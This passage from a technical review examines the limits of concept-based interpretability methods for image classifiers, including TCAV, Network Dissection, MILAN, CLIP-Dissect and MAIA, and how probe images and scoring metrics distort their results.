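This is a good example of what TCAV can add to a list of human concepts. TCAV showed that the network and the doctors differed in how they used a sign that both could detect. But the aneurysms were already on the doctors' list, and TCAV would not have tested a retinal pattern that doctors had never noticed.

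### A separable concept that the network ignores

Schnoor and colleagues distinguish whether a network encodes a concept from whether it uses the concept. The accuracy of the CAV's classifier is evidence about encoding, and the sensitivities are meant to measure use.

TCAV can give a high score to a concept that doesn't affect a network's predictions. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019), Goyal, Feder and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. The network still learned to ignore colour, and its prediction stayed the same when they changed only the colour of a bar. But the TCAV score for colour was 1.0.

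Goyal and colleagues, including Been Kim, the first author of the TCAV article, think the correlation between colour and class probably caused this. For example, it could happen in a layer with two activations, where the first is 1 for vertical bars and −1 for horizontal ones, and the second is 1 for green and −1 for red. The score for "vertical" depends only on the first activation, so its gradient is (1, 0).

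A simple way to calculate a CAV is to take the average activations of the concept images and subtract those of the comparison images. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, recommend this method when the direction itself needs to be stable. Suppose the user takes the images from the training data:

| | Average for green bars | Average for red bars | CAV for "green" | Sensitivity of "vertical" |
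|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data (90% correlation) | (0.8, 1) | (−0.8, −1) | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.62 |
| Balanced images (no correlation) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

Most of the green bars in the training data are vertical, so the CAV for "green" points partly towards "vertical". A step along the CAV therefore raises the score for "vertical" in every image, which gives a TCAV score of 1.0 even though the network ignores colour. Another type of classifier might have found the pure colour direction in this example, but real activations are rarely this simple.

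*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general problem, in which a concept's score includes the contribution of other concepts that occur with it. In the apron example, the score for "female" might partly reflect kitchens if the images for "female" contained more kitchens than the comparison images.

Users can balance their images only for features they think of, such as kitchens, so a feature nobody has noticed can raise the score of a listed concept.

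Goyal and colleagues propose changing the concept in the image itself and measuring how much the output changes. This is easy with coloured bars. Photographs require an image generator that can change one concept without changing anything else, and they acknowledge that their generator only approximates this.

### How often and how much

Quanta Magazine's *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (2019) describes Kim's work as a way to find out how much a specific concept went into a system's decision. But the TCAV score measures the share of images for which a step towards the concept raises the class score, not the size of the increase. Ten images with a sensitivity of 0.001 each would score 1.0, while nine images at 5 and one at −0.001 would score 0.9. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the score uses only the sign of each sensitivity and say that one could use a measure that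 includes its size.

Schnoor and colleagues replace the all-or-nothing count with a smooth one, so that a tiny positive sensitivity no longer counts as much as a large one. Each image contributes Φ(αS), where S is the image's sensitivity, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 10, a sensitivity of 0.18 counts as 0.96, one of 0.01 counts as 0.54, and one of −0.16 counts as 0.05.

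This doesn't fully solve the problem of size. In the version that Schnoor and colleagues consider the most principled, each image contributes the probability that its true sensitivity is positive. As the number of example images grows, that probability approaches 0 or 1 for any sensitivity other than zero, however small, so the smooth score approaches the original one.

TCAV is also limited because it tests one class at a time. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by 0.1 and the tiger score by 0.4, the network becomes more likely to choose "tiger" over "zebra", but "striped" could still have a TCAV score of 1.0 for zebras.

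### Concepts that nobody can supply

Freiesleben argues that TCAV can't reveal which non-human concepts a network relies on, because someone would have to provide examples of them. He suggests that a network might recognise sweaters by a texture that predicts them well but that people don't use. To test for this texture with TCAV, someone would need to collect images that have it, which is difficult if people can't see it.

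TCAV doesn't require a concept to have a name, but someone needs a way to choose the example images. Room corners had no label in Broden, but anyone who noticed that a network responded to them could photograph some and calculate a CAV. A user could also collect images that a network had misclassified, without knowing what they had in common.

The example images don't determine what a CAV represents. Freiesleben gives the example of a set of basketball images in which the basketballs are the only orange objects, so the CAV might stand for "orange". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues more generally that a set of examples doesn't determine the meaning of a concept.

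Kim and colleagues calculated a CAV from photographs of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because of the CEOs' suits and ties. The CAV for "CEO" was at least partly about clothing, and sorting other images by a CAV is a useful way to discover associations like this.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, including Been Kim, tested what happens when the user doesn't know which concept to try. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, after adding a hospital tag to every X-ray from the youngest group. In the networks they counted as flawed, adding the tag to other X-rays changed the network's estimate to the youngest group more than 85% of the time.

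TCAV detected the tag when Adebayo and colleagues tested for it. When they tested only the other, clinical concepts, the concept rankings for a flawed network and a normal one did not differ significantly. The rankings may still have differed, but they did not clearly reveal the flaw. TCAV also failed to detect a network's reliance on blurred backgrounds, even when they tested for blur.

They then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible spurious signals. These were the median ratings for people who saw TCAV results and people who saw no explanation:

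| | Normal network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Normal network, with warning | Flawed network, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that only TCAV users who had received the warning rejected the flawed network. But the warning lowered TCAV users' median ratings of both networks by one point, so the gap between them stayed the same. Medians on a five-point scale are crude, and the X-ray experiment is stronger evidence that TCAV users need to know the signal in advance.

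*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations. In TCAV, this could happen when concepts overlap. For example, a user who had never thought of hospital tags might test for "text" and get a high score. Whether this works depends on how close the user's guesses are to the real signal.

### Testing hypotheses

In TCAV's defence, it was never meant to produce a complete inventory. Kim and colleagues present it as a way to "conduct hypothesis testing on any concept on the fly". They write that an interpretation may leave parts of a network's internal state unexplained and will not cover every human concept, and they list finding concepts automatically as future work.

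This defence is fair, because TCAV is better suited to testing one suspicion, such as one about aprons, than to searching through many concepts. Testing all 1,197 Broden concepts in a single layer with 500 runs each would mean training 598,500 classifiers. Even if none of the concepts mattered to a class and the significance test worked perfectly, about 30 would pass by chance at a threshold of 0.025.

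But the defence also limits what users can conclude from a series of tests. If a hospital tests 20 clinical signs and the results all match its doctors' expectations, it has learned something useful about those signs, but the network's diagnoses could still depend on something it didn't test, such as a tag in the corner of the X-ray.

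## How the results change when the example images change

Network Dissection and TCAV both use labelled images to define each concept. Swapping those images for others with the same labels can change the results a lot, even though the network stays the same.

### One network, two collections of images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, 2022) studied a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They explained the model once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both datasets are part of Broden.

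They first compared the Network Dissection labels of 123 units. These are some of the results:

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | 0.082 | potted plant | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the other three as very different. About half of the units got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

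These units may be polysemantic, with each collection revealing a different thing they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the 0.04 cut-off for both labels, but a polysemantic unit could easily fail that test. Suppose a unit's activation is 10 on horses and 6 on pool tables. Its 0.5% mask falls entirely on horses in a collection where they cover 2% of the pixels, and on pool tables in a collection without horses. The unit responds to both but passes the cut-off for only one label each time. The collections do differ greatly in how often they show a given object. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

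Explanations of whole classes changed as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of concept labels to predict the network's answer. For "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard when the example images came from ADE20k, but plaything and road when they came from Pascal. Pascal presumably has few pictures of hockey arenas, so the fit was based on little relevant data.

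For TCAV, they trained CAVs for 32 fairly common concepts on each collection. The two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Two random directions in the layer's 512-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative, so the two CAVs were hardly more alike than random directions. Yet both sets of CAVs recognised their concepts well in new images from their own collection.

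This could mean that the network represents boxes in ADE20k differently from boxes in Pascal. It could also mean that many directions separate boxes from other things about equally well, and that each training run finds a different one. Training two box CAVs on separate halves of ADE20k would help distinguish these explanations. If those two CAVs were also dissimilar, the change of dataset would not be the main cause.

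Another experiment measured how much the probe images leave out. The network's last layer calculates the scene scores as weighted sums of 512 features. Ramaswamy and colleagues erased those weights and relearned them from the probe images, with the network's original answers as the target. The original weights would have reproduced every answer, but the relearned layer matched the original's answer for only 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's.

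The relearned layer could use all the information in the 512 features, including any that no named concept describes, so the loss came from learning on too few images or on images too unlike the network's training photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues treat these percentages as an upper limit on how much of the network each collection can explain. Adding words to the concept list would not raise this limit, which applies most directly to explanations fitted to the network's answers, as in the hockey example.

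### Features that no probe image activates

Suppose a unit responds strongly only to snow, and "snow" is on the concept list, but a researcher runs Network Dissection on photographs of indoor scenes. The unit's activation would reach 10 on snow, but on these images it never exceeds 1 and is highest on white bed sheets. The method still marks the top 0.5% of activations, so the mask covers the sheets. The IoU with "snow" is zero because no pixel has that label, and the method labels the unit "bedclothes" or gives it no label.

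The inventory missed what the unit does even though the list had the right word, and nothing in the result reveals the error. A researcher could find the problem by running the network on its own training images. If the unit's activation often reaches 10 on those images but never exceeds 1 on the probe images, the probe images lack whatever activates it. This check needs no labels, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

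In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) found a milder case with photographs of faces. Their method looks for images that show a concept, hides the relevant region, and measures how much a network's output changes. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.615 with their reference values when the images came from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, but only 0.463 when they came from UTKFace. UTKFace images show little beyond the face, so hats, necklaces and bald heads are often out of frame. The collections differ in other ways too, so this may not explain the whole drop.

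### Wrong labels in Broden

Images can also have the wrong label. Tokas and colleagues got inconsistent results with a set of 170 Broden concepts, so they tested whether SigLIP, a model that links images and text, could separate each concept's positive images from its negative ones. They expected to find concepts that SigLIP couldn't express, but the concepts with the worst results had mislabeled images. They dropped 27 concepts (16%), including "apron", "beak", "clock", "eye" and "mouth".

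Tokas and colleagues found errors in 27 of 170 concepts, but they used a repackaged version of Broden that consists of cropped images, so this isn't an error rate for the dataset Bau and colleagues built. Many of the 27 are small things such as eyebrows and knobs, which a bad crop could lose even if the original outline was correct. Network Dissection on the original outlines may therefore be unaffected. Some of the other 143 concepts may also have errors, because Tokas and colleagues inspected only the worst results by hand. They also don't report what share of a concept's images was wrong. Anyone who has trained CAVs on the repackaged version should look at the images before trusting the results.

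### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "the network recognises bathrooms by their toilets" assumes that the network can recognise toilets. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by training linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on the features of a ResNet18. They scored each classifier by how well it ranked images with the concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is (normalised average precision). The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes.

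Ramaswamy and colleagues then looked at the five concepts that another explanation method had ranked most important for each of ten scenes. The bathroom scene scored 43.3%, while its five concepts scored 39.9% (toilet), 18.8% (shower), 12.6% (countertop), 11.1% (bathtub) and 9.6% (screen door). For all ten scenes, at least one concept was harder to recognise than the scene. They argue that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

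That rule seems too strict, because several weak clues can add up to a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms more accurately than it recognises the objects it uses to identify them. The comparison is also uneven, since some concepts had little more than ten positive images, while the scene classifier was trained on far more images.

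Very low scores are still a problem for the explanation. "Sculpture" was among the top five concepts for "art gallery" with a score of 0.7%. A direction learned from those images is unlikely to represent sculptures, even if the network can recognize them.

### When "basketball" means "orange"

Freiesleben's basketball example can be worked out with a layer of two activations, one for the ball's shape and seams and one for orange. If every basketball in the concept set is orange and gives (1, 3), and the random comparison images average (0, 0), the difference between the averages is (1, 3), or (0.32, 0.95) when scaled to length 1. An orange traffic cone, at (0, 3), scores 2.85 along this "basketball" CAV, while a blue basketball, at (1, 0), scores 0.32.

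Adding blue and white basketballs would help. If only a third of the balls were orange, the average would be (1, 1), and the CAV would point equally towards basketballs and orange. Changing the comparison images instead could work even better. If they were all orange objects other than basketballs, their average would be (0, 3), and the difference would be (1, 0), the pure basketball direction.

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) deliberately created this kind of entanglement with artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version, every red shape was a triangle, although triangles also came in other colours. Colour was irrelevant to one of the classes, "striped triangles". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, but "red" had a high TCAV score for the class. In another version, all combinations of colour and shape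 were equally likely, and only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers.

Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the score for "red" is misleading. They are probably right, but the network's perfect accuracy doesn't prove it. Every red shape in these images was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence without making a mistake. Testing it with red squares, or changing the colour of the triangles, would show whether it did.

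The artificial images also show that a CAV can represent the absence of other concepts. Each shape had only one colour, and the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from the CAVs for "blue" and "green".

### Comparison images in a skin-cancer test

The choice of comparison images caused more problems in a realistic case, a network that Nicolson and colleagues trained to recognise melanoma. They calculated CAVs for signs that dermatologists use, with 70 images per sign. With random comparison images, the CAVs' classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, accuracy rose to 60–75%.

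But the new CAVs for opposite signs were often more similar to each other than to those for any other sign. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other sign. Both CAVs used the same comparison images, which showed no vascular structures, so both may have mainly represented the presence of visible blood vessels.

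The TCAV scores did not show this. Irregular signs had high scores for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect, and many of the scores agreed across layers. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of CAVs for the medical signs gives meaningful scores, but someone who saw only the scores could easily have thought that the network reasons like a doctor.

### Position and layer

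A CAV has separate weights for each position, so if the stripes are always on the left of the concept images, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by calculating the length of the CAV's weight vector at each position, which gives a map of where in the image the concept matters to the CAV.

They also used the effect to test whether the location of stripes mattered to a network. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes on the left had high scores, while those for stripes on the right often didn't differ from chance. This correctly matches the class, and a single CAV for "striped" could not have shown the difference between left and right.

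CAVs for the same concept can also disagree between layers. Let f be the calculation that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Two CAVs, v₁ and v₂, would have the same effect on the network if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every image. This usually fails because of steps such as ReLU, which sets negative activations to zero. If a = 2 and v₁ = 1, the result rises from 2 to 3. If a = −1, it stays at 0. No single v₂ fits both cases.

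Nicolson and colleagues measured how consistent TCAV results are across layers, using 16 concepts and 6 classes in a ResNet-50. Their score is 1 if a concept's effect has the same sign in every layer and 0 if the layers are evenly split between positive and negative. The average was 0.868, so about 93% of layers gave the majority result. However, 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, and in those cases at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite result. Testing a single layer will usually give the majority result, but a user who tests only one layer can't tell when it doesn't.

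### How variance falls with more images

Even if the concept images stay the same, each TCAV run draws new random images and produces a slightly different CAV. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that a concept might score 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a CAV β_N trained with N random images satisfies

√N (β_N − β_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

as N grows. Here β_∞ is the vector that the CAV settles on with unlimited random images, and Σ describes the spread around it. The total variance of the CAV's entries is therefore roughly

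tr(Σ) / N

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ. Going from 30 random images to 300 cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. Experiments with 10 to 300 random images agreed with this for networks that process images, tables, text, or images and text together.

N is the number of random images, so if the concept set contains only orange basketballs, increasing N would make the CAV more stable, but it would still point towards orange.

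The TCAV score may never stabilize, because it counts only whether each sensitivity is positive. Suppose 60 of 100 zebra photographs have clearly positive sensitivities, 20 have negative ones, and the other 20 are almost zero. A tiny change in the CAV could turn those last 20 from negative to positive and raise the score from 0.6 to 0.8. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as N increased. Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s.

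It is therefore best to use 2,000 random images in a single run to get a stable direction, but to split them into, say, 20 runs of 100 to get a stable TCAV score.

### What the remedies cost

The extra runs take little computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau found that computing time rises in proportion to N, and that doubling the number of runs took about 1.5 times as long. Taking the difference between averages is faster still, at about 46 times the speed of the usual classifier in a measurement they cite.

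Other researchers have changed how the vector is calculated. Wenkmann and Garreau describe pattern-based CAVs, which Pahde and colleagues introduced in 2025. This method finds the direction that best follows how strongly a concept is present, instead of the boundary that best separates two sets of images, and is reportedly less sensitive to noise. But it probably wouldn't separate "basketball" from "orange" if every basketball is orange, because the strengths of the two concepts rise together.

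Nicolson and colleagues recommend training CAVs in several layers, comparing the CAVs of related concepts, and mapping how each CAV depends on position in the image. At 500 runs per layer, testing one concept in five layers requires training 2,500 classifiers. The user may still not get an answer, as in the melanoma case, but that is better than getting a wrong one.

The most direct remedy is to use probe images that resemble the network's training images, as Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that few large image collections have concept labels. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, describe an "enormous human cost" of labelling concepts by hand. Following the suggestion to drop hard-to-learn concepts takes almost no work, but it shortens the list, and the network may depend on some of the concepts removed.

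Tokas and colleagues hide the concept in the image instead of using a vector. This took 238 seconds in their face experiment, compared with 350 for TCAV on the same processor. Its results also agreed better with their reference values, with a correlation of 0.615 against TCAV's 0.319, but they had produced those values by hiding concepts too, which favours their method.

To answer this objection, they added a coloured block to growing shares of the training images, so that networks could rely on the block instead of real concepts. Their method's concept scores fell as the networks came to depend on the block, while TCAV's scores showed no significant relationship with that dependence. Their method can't test concepts that have no specific location in an image, such as lighting, and it still needs images in which the concept appears.

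### How many concepts people can use

Longer lists and more tests also mean more work for the reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to tick the concepts they saw in a photograph and predict which of four scenes the network had chosen. Each explanation gave every concept a weight for each scene, and the interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts. One group saw ten example images per scene instead of these explanations.

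| Explanation | Median time per image | Share of concepts recognised | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | Not applicable | 60.0% |

Anyone who ticked every concept correctly would have reached the right scene each time, because the researchers used only photographs for which the explanation agreed with the network. The errors therefore came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. The advantage of concepts over example images is too small to mean much, given how widely the results varied within each group.

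Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using at most 32 concepts. The evidence for this limit is mostly about preference. When workers chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82% picked 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% picked 64. Their predictions were about as good with 32 concepts as with 8, and nobody attempted the prediction task with more than 32. The workers also knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation.

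An inventory can hold thousands of concepts even if each explanation is limited to 32. But a person or program then has to choose which concepts to leave out, and a concept that looks unimportant on one set of probe images may rank at the top on another.

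## Replacing the fixed list with free-text descriptions

To add a concept to Broden, someone has to think of it and then outline it in many images. From 2022, researchers tried to get around this by having programs describe units in ordinary English. MILAN writes a phrase for each unit. CLIP-Dissect still picks from a list, but the list can have 20,000 words and needs no labelled images. Both can give labels that Broden lacks, but they depend on models that learned from people's descriptions of images, which also have gaps.

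### Writing a phrase for each unit

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) began by collecting human descriptions of units. They took about 20,000 units from seven networks, found the 15 images that activated each unit most, and highlighted the regions where the unit was most active. For each unit, three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each wrote one sentence summarising what the regions showed, which gave about 60,000 descriptions.

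They trained two models on these descriptions. The first estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions E with the phrase d. The second estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use that phrase for any unit at all. For a new unit, MILAN generates 50 likely phrases and picks the one with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The second term favours phrases that people rarely use for other units. Suppose "grass" has a probability of 0.10 for this unit and 0.05 for units in general, while "grass near animals" has 0.06 and 0.0001. With natural logarithms, "grass" scores −2.30 + 0.60 = −1.70, and "grass near animals" scores −2.81 + 1.84 = −0.97. MILAN would output the more specific phrase, although people are less likely to use it for this unit.

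To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on six of the networks at a time and compared its phrases for the seventh with the human descriptions. They used BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. On four image classifiers, MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, Network Dissection 0.21 to 0.25, and compositional formulas 0.01 to 0.03.

The fixed-list methods were at a disadvantage in this comparison, because a single word or a string of ANDs and ORs doesn't read like a sentence from a Mechanical Turk worker. The human descriptions are also an uncertain standard. Three people described one unit as "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". For the same four classifiers, agreement between people was only 0.17 to 0.27, lower than MILAN's agreement with them. This is probably because MILAN's short, general phrases can partly match several conflicting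 descriptions, not because it understands units better than people do.

Changing the captioning model made little difference. *DeViL* (2023) reports an average BERTScore of 0.362 for MILAN on these descriptions, 0.381 for an existing captioning model called ClipCap, and 0.382 for its own model.

### "Grass" and "grass near animals"

Hernandez and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that was active on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass without animals nearby.

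Network Dissection would probably label such a unit "grass", because its mask lies on grass. This label is correct but incomplete. It would lead a reader to expect the unit to respond to an empty football pitch, although the free-text label implies that it won't.

A logical formula over Broden's labels can't easily express this either. Formulas combine labels pixel by pixel, and hardly any pixel is labeled both grass and sheep, so "grass AND sheep" would cover almost nothing. An English description can use the word "near" to relate two regions.

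Free text can also make labels worse. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) compares labels for units in an early layer of ResNet-50. For unit 38, Network Dissection gave "veined", CLIP-Dissect gave "snorkeling", and MILAN gave "fluorescent blue and green objects". MILAN's phrase is the most plausible for an early layer, which usually detects simple patterns and colours. "Snorkeling", from the method with the largest word list, describes a situation where blue-green is common.

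People can also search free-text descriptions. Hernandez and colleagues described units in networks trained on ImageNet photographs with blurred faces, and searched the descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose". They inspected the results by hand and found 142 units selective for human faces, compared with 213 in networks trained on the original photographs. Some of the 142 seemed to prefer female or Asian faces. The researchers had not searched for those preferences, but they found these units only because they had thought to search for faces.

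They used the same approach on a network trained on pictures that often had the class name written in a corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. On pictures with random names in the corner, deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy from 58.8% to 63.7%. Part of that gain came from using those same pictures to decide how many units to delete. When the number was chosen without them, the gain was 3.1 points. The descriptions still helped, since deleting units without regard to their descriptions gained less than one point.

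### Scoring units against 20,000 words

CLIP-Dissect relies on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. The dot product of an image's vector and a word's vector therefore indicates how well the word fits the image.

To label a unit, CLIP-Dissect takes three steps:

1. Calculate how well every word on the list fits every probe image, according to CLIP.
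2. Run the same images through the network under study and record the unit's average activation on each.
3. Choose the word whose pattern of fits best matches the unit's pattern of activations.

The choice of similarity measure in the third step greatly affects accuracy. In ResNet-50's output layer, where each unit stands for a known class, plain cosine similarity gave the correct class name for only 15.9% of units, while Oikarinen and Weng's preferred measure gave it for 95.0%. Their measure uses the 100 images that activate a unit most and favours words that fit these images better than they fit other units' top images.

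CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. It can also name things that appear in none of the probe images, whereas a method that scores units by IoU with outlined objects would give those things a score of zero. Using probe images without dogs or birds, it gave the correct breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the correct species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, presumably because the pictures that activated those units were also the ones CLIP scored as similar to "heron".

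The output layer also allows a test of whether a longer list helps. Oikarinen and Weng compared each unit's label with its class name, using a language model that scores how close two texts are in meaning:

| Method | Available labels | Average similarity to the class name |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 0.30 |
| MILAN | Free text | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden | 0.42 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 words | 0.42 |
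| CLIP-Dissect | 10,000 words | 0.47 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 20,000 words | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect | The 1,000 class names | 0.97 |

Expanding the list from 3,000 to 20,000 words improved the labels, but replacing it with the 1,000 correct class names improved them far more. Many ImageNet classes have multi-word names, such as "great white heron", which a list of single words can't contain. Nobody has a list of the correct names for hidden layers, so the 0.97 figure doesn't show how good the labels are there.

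CLIP-Dissect did better than Network Dissection even with Broden's labels, although it used different probe images. When both methods used the same images and labels on a scene classifier, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly and Network Dissection named 44%. Some of Network Dissection's errors therefore came from its scoring rather than its fixed list of labels.

### A language model that runs experiments

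MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use a unit's activations on a fixed set of images. MAIA (Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent), which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, can also generate new images. According to *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025), MAIA's model, which processes both images and text, receives a question about a unit, generates a hypothesis, and tests it over several rounds before answering.

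*AnyBottle* (2026) includes the instructions for a recent version. The model writes short programs that can retrieve the images that activate a unit most, generate images from text, edit existing images, and measure the unit's response to any of them. It revises its hypothesis after each result and must give an answer after 25 rounds.

With these tools, MAIA could run the picket-fence test needed for the "vertical rails" unit. It could also erase the sheep from an image of a meadow to test the description "grass near animals".

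It is much slower and more expensive than matching words. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports a cost of about $65 for 100 units of ResNet-50's last block, which would come to roughly $1,300 for all 2,048. The first attempt produced no description for about 10 of those 100 units and about 20 of 100 units in a vision transformer. The open-source models tried as replacements failed to write working code or lost track of the images.

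That problem has since eased. *LINE* cites OpenMAIA, a 2025 version built on open-source models, and the instructions in *AnyBottle* are a compact variant for models that run locally. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) adapts MAIA's tools to look for visual attributes a model relies on. Its agent can reuse results from earlier experiments and summarise what a set of images has in common, including features that aren't objects or other nameable content.

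### Generating images to check a description

Hidden layers have no class names to compare descriptions with, so researchers need another way to check them. If a unit detects "pool tables", pictures of pool tables should activate it. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) therefore used an image generator to make 50 pictures from each description, and compared the unit's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs.

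The main score, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen generated picture activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph does. A useless description should score about 0.5. For output units, the true class names scored 0.98 to 0.99 and random names scored 0.44 to 0.49, so the test works where the correct description is known.

Kopf and colleagues then scored three methods on 50 units in a late layer of each of six networks. One of these methods, INVERT, can combine labels with logical operators, but here it had to choose one of the dataset's labels. INVERT was the closest method in the comparison to an older fixed-list method, since they did not score Network Dissection.

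| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, objects | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50, objects | 0.44 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16, objects | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| DINO ViT-S/8, objects | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet161, scenes | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| ResNet50, scenes | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

INVERT, with its fixed list, matched or beat CLIP-Dissect on five of the six networks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC in the first place. CLIP-Dissect's list contained the dataset's labels as well as 20,000 common words, so we can't tell how much the common words contributed. But the table gives little reason to think that a large vocabulary makes descriptions better in these late layers.

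MILAN scored barely above chance. Kopf and colleagues note that it often produced phrases such as "white areas", which are hard for an image generator to draw. A low score can therefore mean that the description was wrong, or that it was correct but the generator couldn't draw it. This ambiguity matters most in early layers, where correct descriptions are likely to be abstract and every method generally scored lower.

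### Scores that reward the wrong description

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested the metrics used to score descriptions. They proposed the Missing Labels Test and the Extra Labels Test, which check whether a metric gives a lower score when a description leaves out much of what a unit responds to, or includes much that it doesn't. Many common metrics failed, including both of those in CoSy (AUC and the difference between average activations).

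AUC can score a description that is too narrow as highly as an accurate one. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and 12% of the ordinary photographs show dogs. Generated pictures of dogs will rank above the 88% of photographs without dogs and about half of the rest, for an AUC of 0.94. Generated pictures of poodles will also score 0.94, because poodles activate the unit as much as other dogs do, even though "poodle" leaves out most of what the unit detects.

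Checking a description only against the images that activate a unit most has the opposite flaw, because it doesn't catch descriptions that are too broad. "Animal" fits all the top images of a dog unit, so it looks as good as "dog". The Mechanical Turk ratings of Network Dissection's labels and CLIP-Dissect's descriptions both had this weakness. Raters gave CLIP-Dissect's descriptions 3.57 out of 5 and randomly chosen words 2.61. This is good evidence that the descriptions are better than random words, but not that they are specific enough.

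Adding random images to the top ones doesn't solve this. Suppose a unit detects only poodles, its description is "dog", and dogs appear in 0.5% of the images, as they do in ADE20k. Ten random images will contain no dog 95% of the time, so nothing in the sample contradicts the description. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that metrics that sample this way also fail their tests. Researchers still use this sampling. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) checks each description against further positive examples and random negative ones, though it calls the result a lightweight proxy. Using other breeds of dog as negatives would be a harder test.

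The high scores for CLIP-Dissect and INVERT therefore don't rule out labels that are too narrow, because an ImageNet class name can score well for a unit that responds to a whole family of related classes.

### What the new methods can't name

With CLIP-Dissect, anyone can add "vertical rails" by editing a text file, but someone still has to think of the concept. Adding every imaginable concept isn't a good solution either. Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025) warn in *CE-FAM* that too large a concept set makes their own CLIP-based method more vulnerable to noise from irrelevant concepts.

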